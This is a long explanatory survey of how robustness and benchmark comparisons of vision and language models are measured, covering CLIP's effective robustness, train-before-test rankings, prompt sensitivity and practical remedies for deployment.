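CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same.

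"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. The study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then compared a model trained on the images with this text to one trained on the same images with class labels. Both models followed the usual ImageNet trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

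Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a model trained on the images without the captions and fine-tuned it on labels that a program extracted by searching the captions for class names. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and had similar effective robustness. The robustness came from the images, and the captions had mattered mainly because they made it easy to collect varied ones.

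But varied images may help either by teaching a model to recognise objects in styles it has never seen or by including the styles in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, which seemed to favour the first explanation.

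*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, suggested the opposite. It found that the pruned training set still contained at least 11 million sketches, paintings and other renditions, because the earlier study had removed near-copies of the test sketches but not sketches in general. The researchers therefore trained CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural photos, and compared it with a CLIP model trained on the same set with 16 million of the photos replaced by renditions.

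| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photos and renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The photos-only model kept its effective robustness on shifted photos, so varied photos help with new photos. It lost most of its advantage on sketches and art. These training sets are smaller than CLIP's original 400 million images, but the loss was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million, so more photos alone are unlikely to close the gap.

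However, a model may not need to see every object in every style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP can do as well or better on a style when its training data leaves out some object classes in that style.

CLIP's results on handwritten digits fit the same explanation. Its training data contained almost no images like those in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, lower than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels.

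### How the reference set can reverse the result

If CLIP had already seen many sketches, ImageNet was an odd choice of reference. The baseline assumes that reference accuracy measures how well a model does on familiar data. ImageNet accuracy measures this for models trained on ImageNet, but not for models trained on Flickr or web images.

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a held-out part of YFCC.

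An invented example shows how the same scores can support both conclusions:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | YFCC accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Q, trained on YFCC | 50% | 75% | 60% |

1. With ImageNet as the reference, the tester fits the baseline to models like P. It predicts 60% for a reference accuracy of 75%, which means that the shift halves the odds.
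2. Q's ImageNet accuracy is only 50%, so the baseline predicts 33% for it. Q actually scores 60% and appears to have 27 points of effective robustness.
3. With YFCC as the reference, the tester fits the baseline to models like Q, and it again halves the odds.
4. P's YFCC accuracy is 50%, so the baseline predicts 33%. Now P appears to have the extra 27 points.

In each case, the model that trained on other data has a low reference score, and the low prediction makes its shifted score look impressive. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference scores, $x$ and $y$, at once:

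$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

If the two references count equally, P and Q get the same prediction, and neither is more robust than the other. The real models behaved similarly. The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over four shifted sets, and includes models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web.

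| Comparison | Trained on | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. Some of the drop in measured effective robustness was expected, because a second predictor can't make a regression fit worse, and the LAION score also helps identify which models trained on LAION. But the improvement in fit is too large to dismiss. On ImageNet-R, the share of variance that the baseline explained (on the logit scale) rose from 22% to 98%. The method also worked on CLIP models that were not used in the fit. For downloaded models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained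 on ImageNet-R.

Crabbé and colleagues knew of Shi and colleagues' result but kept ImageNet as their reference. They write that, by this standard, most zero-shot CLIP models are "without doubt" more robust than supervised or fine-tuned ones. They also divided accuracy under distribution shift by ImageNet accuracy, a ratio that needs no baseline, and reached similar conclusions.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. CLIP is useful to someone who needs to classify both photos and sketches, whatever the reason for its success. But its score on sketches is little help in predicting how it will handle a style missing from its training data, and results from Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues' photos-only model suggest it would do badly.

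*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) looks for a better predictor within ImageNet. Across 75 models, ImageNet accuracy did not predict accuracy on shifted data when standard models and models trained on captioned images were considered together. The severity of a model's mistakes was a better predictor. Severity is the distance between the wrong and right answers in a tree of categories, so mistaking one bird for another is a smaller error than mistaking a bird for a boat. This measure needs no second reference set, but someone has to supply the tree.

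### When better models do worse

Effective robustness depends on a stable relation between the two accuracies, and newer studies have found that averages can hide exceptions. Suppose 100 shifted questions include 30 on which a common shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In this invented case, the model with the higher reference accuracy wins overall but gets only half as many of those 30 right:

| | 70 ordinary questions | 30 misleading questions | Total |
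|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reference accuracy | 63 right | 6 right | 69 |
| Lower reference accuracy | 50 right | 12 right | 62 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used shifted datasets for such groups. They found coherent subsets, some making up more than half of the dataset, in which models with higher reference accuracy did worse. An upward trend over a whole dataset therefore may not hold in every part of it. Because the search looked for examples that break the trend, it cannot show how often users will meet them.

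*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a close positive relationship between reference accuracy and shifted accuracy can be a sign of a poor test. Suppose that most reviews mentioning a certain director are positive. A model that learns this shortcut will gain accuracy on similar reviews and lose it on negative reviews that mention the director. If the shifted data contains no such negative reviews, the shortcut does no harm, and models with better reference accuracy still have better shifted accuracy. By this argument, most leading datasets are poorly designed for detecting harmful shortcuts. They may still be good tests for users whose data shifts in the same mild way.

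Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relation, so that shifted accuracy falls as reference accuracy rises. A tester can still fit a line in this case, but doing better than predicted means little when the line predicts that models with higher reference accuracy will do worse under shift.

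### Applying the method to language models

Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot question-answering models had higher effective robustness than fine-tuned ones. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the reference dataset and fitted the baseline to fully fine-tuned models. Model size, architecture, and two training methods designed to improve robustness made little difference to effective robustness.

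This comparison has the same weakness as the one between CLIP and ImageNet models. The fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD and the zero-shot models had not, at least not deliberately, so SQuAD was a more familiar reference for the fine-tuned models. A low SQuAD score leads to low predicted scores on the other datasets, so an ordinary score there looks robust. The parallel is imperfect because the zero-shot models had probably trained on a lot of Wikipedia text, but part of their advantage may still come from the choice of reference. Shi and colleagues left extending their method to language data for later work.

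That extension is hardly possible for commercial language models. The method requires a reference set that matches each model's training data, which developers keep secret. Shi and colleagues also fitted each ImageNet baseline to more than 100 models, many of which they trained themselves on different amounts and mixtures of data. Nobody outside a large developer can make 100 versions of a commercial model. It is also unclear what should count as the training distribution of a model that has gone through several later stages of training.

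A tester could still use a common reference, such as film reviews, and report that one model does better on tweets than its film-review score predicts, without claiming that tweets are unfamiliar to the model.

The result might not carry over to a third dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open language models on a small number of natural language inference examples and tested them on seven other datasets. For these results, they trained each model on 128 examples from SNLI, the reference dataset. Guessing would score 50% on every dataset.

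| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The two models are close on SNLI and MNLI. OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail, a set of science questions, while OLMo2 is 20 points ahead on PAWS, where OPT does no better than guessing. Someone who tested only on SciTail or only on PAWS would pick the wrong model as more robust on the other dataset.

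At each stage of a model's fine-tuning, Boglioni and colleagues also calculated how far its score on every shifted dataset was above or below the value predicted from its reference score. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one dataset tended to do so on another. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with no pattern across datasets, model families or sizes. Scores can fluctuate randomly during a single training run, which would weaken any real pattern. The study is also only indirect evidence about zero-shot use, because it tested fine-tuned models on one kind of task.

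CLIP's results differ just as much between kinds of test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tested CLIP on images that each had the name of a wrong object written on them. CLIP did about 35% worse than standard models on these images, although it had done well on sketches. The attack exploited the connection CLIP had learned between pictures and text.

### Two versions of the same questions

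Testers who cannot choose a fair reference set can still compare a model's answers to original questions with its answers to altered versions. The subject, source and difficulty stay nearly the same, so testers can attribute a drop in accuracy to the alteration without knowing what the model was trained on. The main exception is when the original questions have leaked into the training data, because the model may have memorised them.

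*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tests robustness on mathematics problems in several languages, using variants that change details such as names and numbers. The median drop in accuracy was almost three times as large in Twi, a language of Ghana, as in Chinese, for both open and closed models. Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Some of these drops may have occurred because models had memorised answers to leaked problems, which no longer work when the numbers change, and not because the models had trouble with new wording.

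Pairing does not remove the problem of unequal starting points. In Brittlebench, word-level noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 72.1% and Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 34.1%. How much worse Llama did depends on the scale:

| Measure of the loss | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Share of original accuracy | 8% | 22% |
| Share of the lead over guessing (about 22%) | 11% | 44% |
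| Factor by which the odds fell | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The noise did almost equal damage to both models when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which the logit baseline uses, but four times as much damage to Llama as to the other model when measured by accuracy above chance. Accuracy above chance is more informative for multiple-choice questions because the odds don't account for guessing.

With enough models, a tester could plot accuracy on the altered questions against accuracy on the originals and fit a baseline, as image researchers do, without knowing the models' training data. If there are only a few models, comparing those with similar accuracy on the original questions is safer, because every scale then gives nearly the same ranking.

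## Unequal preparation, and training every model before the test

A zero-shot test gives every model the same prompt, but some models have had much more training on the task than others. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, while another used hardly any. If the first model scores higher, or loses less accuracy when the questions contain typos, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is greater ability or more training on that kind of question.

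*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Unlike a leak, it doesn't require the test questions themselves to get into the training data. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instructions and answers into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures gave the best benchmark scores.

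All of this is legitimate, since people want models that can answer questions. Likewise, a developer who adds misspelt questions to the training data because customers misspell things is improving the product. But a researcher would be wrong to then credit the model's size or design for its small drop in accuracy on misspelt questions.

### How the newer models lost their lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been through pretraining only, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention task-like training data at around that time. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers estimated the newer models' lead at equal computing power:

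$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. Below the threshold $c_e$, computation does not affect accuracy, and above it accuracy rises at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19.1 points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained the most, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by double digits.

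The fine-tuning removed only the difference between old and new models. Accuracy still rose steadily with pretraining computation, so large differences between models remained.

The researchers also reproduced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the real newer models. After both groups received the same further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

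A change of format had a similar effect. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In a completion (or "cloze") test, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Completion, before fine-tuning | Multiple choice, before fine-tuning | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
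|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions test the same knowledge in both formats, but the newer models lead only when they have to pick a letter. This suggests that their lead comes from practice with multiple choice. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, because memorised answers should help in both formats.

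Newer models may still be better. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train, but it needs far less computation to run because it has 8 billion parameters rather than 70 billion. The evidence on large models is also limited, since only five of the 56 models had more than 14 billion parameters and only one of those five was new.

The method assumes that more training on the task eventually stops helping. If one model has already been trained on a million multiple-choice questions and another on none, training both on 100,000 more makes them equally prepared only if the benefit has levelled off by then. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. Older models caught up after this training, which is some evidence for it on these tasks.

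### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general way of comparing models. It works as follows:

1. Choose benchmarks that come with training data, in this case at least 1,000 examples each, and set some examples aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's training data. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, with five passes through the data, and tried three learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step.
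3. Keep the version that does best on the validation examples.
4. Test that version zero-shot on the benchmark's test questions.
5. Rank the models on each benchmark and compare the rankings.

Fine-tuning each of the 61 models separately for each of the 24 benchmarks produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. If equal preparation removes a distortion, the rankings from different benchmarks should agree more after fine-tuning than before.

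Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order. For $K$ models,

$$\tau=\frac{(\text{pairs in the same order})-(\text{pairs in opposite order})}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Four models form six pairs. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking reverses one pair and leaves five in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

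The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 for the released models and 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so it rose from 76% to 88%. Two benchmarks typically ranked about 440 of the 1,830 pairs in opposite orders before training and about 220 afterwards.

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two exceptions pair Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations, with CommonsenseQA and MathQA, and in both cases agreement fell. NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions in their own words, gained the most. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

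Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the overall average only to 0.61. Zhang and colleagues consider such examples weaker preparation than fine-tuning.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, had not improved on them after fine-tuning. The average therefore covers only benchmarks on which fine-tuning usually worked.

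Fine-tuning might also create agreement by making all models alike in some superficial way. To check this, before fine-tuning the models, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each one predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. For base models, the resulting ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

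### Most of the agreement is about size

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it is easy for benchmarks to agree that a very large model beats a tiny one. Tau is much lower when the models are of similar size:

| Models compared | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.88 |
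| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The Pythia models differ mainly in size, and their rankings on different benchmarks agree almost perfectly after training. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 64% of the time after training, compared with 60% before. Someone whose hardware can run only models of that size still learns little from one benchmark about which model will do best on another task.

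Zhang and colleagues left out models above 14 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power. Even the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier study is one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3. Training every model before the test is therefore unproven for the largest models, which are the hardest to retrain.

To fine-tune a closed model, the tester also needs the developer's permission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies do not make fine-tuning easy, and argue that those companies are at fault. Even if they are right, a tester who has to compare closed models now still can't use the method on them. The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks no longer include.

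### One labelled example and a majority vote

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) propose a version that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In the first stage, the model trains on a single question with a known answer and is rewarded for answering correctly. This teaches it what kind of reply the task requires. In the second stage, it writes 32 answers to each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. This stage doesn't use the correct answers to the test questions. The tester then scores the trained model as usual.

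Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to variants that other groups had trained from it. In published results, the variants scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model on mathematics. After every model had been through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

The size of the change is uncertain because the "before" scores come from other papers, which may have used different prompts and settings. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the published scores were 0.6% for a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters and 50.0% for a variant with further training. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the base model scored 40.5% and the variant scored 46.3%. The 0.6% score suggests that most of the base model's replies were unusable, not that it could solve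 almost none of the problems. The variant's drop of nearly four points may reflect different test settings more than any harm from the procedure's training.

The single labelled example can be essential. On a set of medical cases, Wang and Heckel skipped it with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model soon diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%. A majority vote rewards agreement among replies, which a model can easily achieve by always giving the same diagnosis. The reliance on agreement also makes the method unsuitable for programming tasks, where two correct programs can look quite different.

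Ordinary fine-tuning has a different weakness, which is that scores depend heavily on the training data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from one of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Changing the labelled example in their own method moved the result by less than one point. The comparison used only one model, so it doesn't show whether rankings depend on the data too. If a dataset suits some models better than others, training them all on it won't prepare them equally.

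Training on the test questions, even without the answers, might improve a model's score on those particular questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models are unlikely to have gained much from seeing the particular questions. This result doesn't rule out that the models learned habits that help only on MATH500, since training on half of MuSR had also helped with the other half. The check also used only small models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters.

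The method takes less time than full preparation. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, an ordinary test took 19 minutes, the two-stage method took about two hours in all, and fine-tuning followed by a test took over ten hours.

### The score a user gets today

The case for testing models as released is that most users will never retrain them. On the medical cases, Gemma-3-1B diagnosed 21.9% correctly as released and 42.3% after Wang and Heckel's training. A clinic that installs the released model gets the lower accuracy, whatever the model's potential. If a model answers better because its developer trained it on similar cases, the clinic's patients still benefit.

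Zhang and colleagues accept this. They describe direct evaluation as useful for judging whether a model is ready for use now, and say that comparing potential should complement it. But they object to the idea that users can simply pick a benchmark close to their own task. Even benchmarks that supposedly measure the same skill ranked the released models quite differently. The average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55 for the released models and 0.84 after training.

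That objection is a good reason to distrust rankings from public benchmarks, but it does not apply to a company that tests the released models on its own customers' messages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not ban such training, which became common. Someone who wants to find the best runner should let everyone train at altitude first, but someone who needs a runner for a race in Mexico City tomorrow should choose whoever is fastest there today.

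### Does equal training change who is robust?

These three studies ranked models by accuracy. None measured whether a model's accuracy falls less under typos or rewording once every model has had the same practice. Zhang and colleagues included ANLI among their benchmarks, and its average agreement with the others rose from 0.54 to 0.78. But ANLI has no unaltered questions to compare against, so it also ranks models only by accuracy. The models had also just trained on ANLI examples, which made its style of trick less new to them. Wang and Heckel used questions from GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K built to test robustness, but only to check that its ranking of models matched the one from GSM8K.

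A few other studies combine training with robustness tests on a smaller scale. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned three Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Before and after training, each model ranked the same passages under ten differently worded instructions, none of which appeared in training. Choi scored each ranking on a scale that gives more credit for putting relevant passages near the top, and took the standard deviation of the ten scores as the model's sensitivity. Here it is in points out of 100:

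| Model | As released | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

As released, the smallest model was about seven times as sensitive as the largest. After equal training, it was three times as sensitive with the short instruction and 1.6 times as sensitive with the detailed one. Much of the difference in robustness between these models therefore came from how well they could do the task before this training. With the detailed instruction, the trained 4B model was less sensitive than the 8B model, but the difference is small and Choi does not report a test of it.

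The reductions for the two smaller models are statistically reliable. For the 8B model, neither change is statistically reliable, but the difference between the two training instructions is. The choice of training instruction can therefore affect the result even when a tester gives every model the same training data.

The scoring method matters too. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive after training when Choi scored its written answers, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. Over 99% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the difference.

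More general training leaves models much more sensitive to prompt wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others covering different kinds of task. They compared several training methods, including some designed to make models robust to rewording. With every method, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 40% to 57% of performance. In Choi's study, the same gap for the smallest model after training with the short instruction was about 14% of its average score. The two studies use different measures, but training on the task itself probably explains part of the difference.

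Showing a model several wordings of each task during training helped the smallest models most. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average score on the worst prompt rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, several of these training methods lowered the worst-prompt score. As in Choi's study, the benefit was least certain for a model that was already fairly steady across wordings.

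The closest evidence on distribution shift comes from Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025). In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, they fine-tuned three closed models on 10,000 SNLI examples and then tested them on other natural language inference datasets. The hard group of datasets includes all three rounds of ANLI. The table compares two of the models before and after fine-tuning.

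| Model | SNLI | Hard shifted datasets | Other shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, as released | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, as released | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

After equal training, the two models scored almost the same on SNLI, which is the aim of train-before-test. Their order reversed on the easier shifted datasets, where GPT-4o-mini led by four points as released and trailed by two after training. On the hard datasets Gemini stayed ahead, but its lead halved. Equal training can therefore change a robustness ranking, at least for this pair of models.

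Whether the training data is clean also matters. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks raised the share of tasks that models solved at the first attempt from 26.1% to 30.9%. Fine-tuning on altered tasks raised it slightly less, to 29.9%, but the models then coped better with altered tests. If a tester prepares every model with altered examples, the test measures how well models learn to handle those alterations, whereas with clean examples it measures how robust they are without such practice.

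No study appears to have given dozens of models the same training, measured each one's loss on altered questions, and compared the resulting ranking with that of the released models. Training would take the most compute, but Zhang and colleagues have already fine-tuned 1,464 models, and running those on misspelt versions of the same test questions would require only inference.

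## What the result says about a model in use or after adaptation

Suppose a zero-shot test finds that typos lower a model's accuracy from 85% to 75%. A company that uses the model unchanged should expect a similar loss on similar inputs, because it will run the same weights that were tested. If the company fine-tunes the model first, the weights will change, and the 75% will no longer be a measurement of the model it uses.

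### One weakness in many products

Companies that build on the same released model inherit its weaknesses. Suppose three shops use three different models to spot urgent complaints, and each model independently misses 5% of them. The chance that all three would miss the same complaint is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. If the shops use the same model with similar prompts, the chance is closer to 1 in 20. If one shop's software then missed a customer's complaint because of how the customer writes, the other two would probably miss it too.

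*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI products that run on the same model, GPT-6 Luna. One is an ordinary text generator, and the other, OpenAI Decisions, returns a probability for each permitted answer. The researchers tested several systems, including these two, on whether social-media posts expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. They scored each system by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. The two products averaged 0.706 and 0.707, with no significant difference on any dataset.

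Both products scored about 21 points below a fine-tuned model on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts, so a customer would have gained almost nothing by switching from one to the other. Jev, another company's system, also trailed the fine-tuned model, by 18 points, so some of the shortfall may come from how people labelled GoEmotions rather than from a defect in GPT-6 Luna.

The same study has a clearer example of a weakness that lies in a model's weights. The researchers tested four versions of their question, which differed in wording and in the order of the options. The scores of Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the versions, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 for the three best zero-shot systems. The model was just as unstable when the researchers read the probabilities of the four labels instead of its written answer. Different training avoided most of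 this instability, since Strands Decider 2B, which was trained differently from the same base model, had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

### What users can do without retraining

The simplest remedy is to choose another model. Switching from Qwen3.5-2B to Strands Decider 2B would have raised the average score by 9.7 points and more than halved the response time, without increasing model size. Switching helps less when the current model is already among the best. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents and found that the three companies' leading models were about equally reliable.

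Cleaning the input works best when a program can undo the change exactly. In Brittlebench, putting quotation marks around the question lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points. Stripping the marks restores the original prompt, and therefore the original accuracy, with almost no computation. A spelling corrector is less reliable because it can't always recover what the writer meant. It can turn "plnats" back into "plants", but it can't detect that a customer who typed 51 meant 15, and it may replace an unusual product name with a common word. A company should therefore also run the corrector on clean messages to see how much damage it does.

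Adding worked examples to the prompt is cheap but doesn't reliably make a model more robust. Ten examples of 100 tokens each add 1,000 tokens to every request, which costs $3 per thousand requests at Kimi K3's launch price, or $0.30 if the provider has cached the examples. In Brittlebench, examples slightly reduced the average drop for Llama 3.3 70B but increased it for Qwen3-8B. A company therefore has to test its own prompt with and without examples.

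Another option is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the model is right with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance that most of five answers are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

Taking the majority vote of five answers raises a 70% chance of a right answer to 84%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on the others, and it takes five times as many model runs. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tried voting with Flan-T5 on contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical questions with different answers. Only two of the datasets showed an increase in the share of groups that the model got entirely right.

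Some studies report how often at least one of several attempts is right, which makes asking repeatedly look more useful than it is. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ten kinds of puzzle, sampling 16 answers to each question. A single attempt was right 17.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right for 29.4% of the questions. Users gain from this only if they can recognise the right answer, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. On a yes-or-no puzzle the figure rose from 59.4% to 98.4%, but 16 random guesses would also almost always include the right answer. On three other kinds of puzzle, every attempt at every question failed, so no way of choosing among the answers would have helped.

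A model can also check its own answer. In her master's thesis, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) had models answer a question, comment on whether the answer was correct, and then make a final choice. The method clearly beat the models' ordinary answers and consistently beat asking them to reason step by step, but it takes three rounds of generation per question instead of one. Candussio gave the models passages containing the relevant facts, so the gain could be smaller if search software sometimes finds the wrong documents.

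Letting models reason for longer has given mixed results on misspelt questions, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable as agents. Reliability improved less than accuracy. At K3's launch price, 4,000 extra reasoning tokens add 6 cents to the cost of an answer.

Finally, a company can send doubtful cases to people, if it can tell which cases are doubtful. A model's stated confidence may be accurate on average and still be useless for this. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the errors. What matters here is discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure as

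$$D=\frac{\text{pairs in which the success has the higher confidence}}{\text{all pairs of one success and one failure}}$$

If the confidence values were random, $D$ would be about 0.5. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and staff check the 200 answers with the lowest confidence and correct every error they find. With random confidence values, those 200 answers would contain about 20 of the 100 errors, and accuracy would rise from 90% to 92%. If they contained 70 of the errors, accuracy would rise to 97% for the same amount of staff time.

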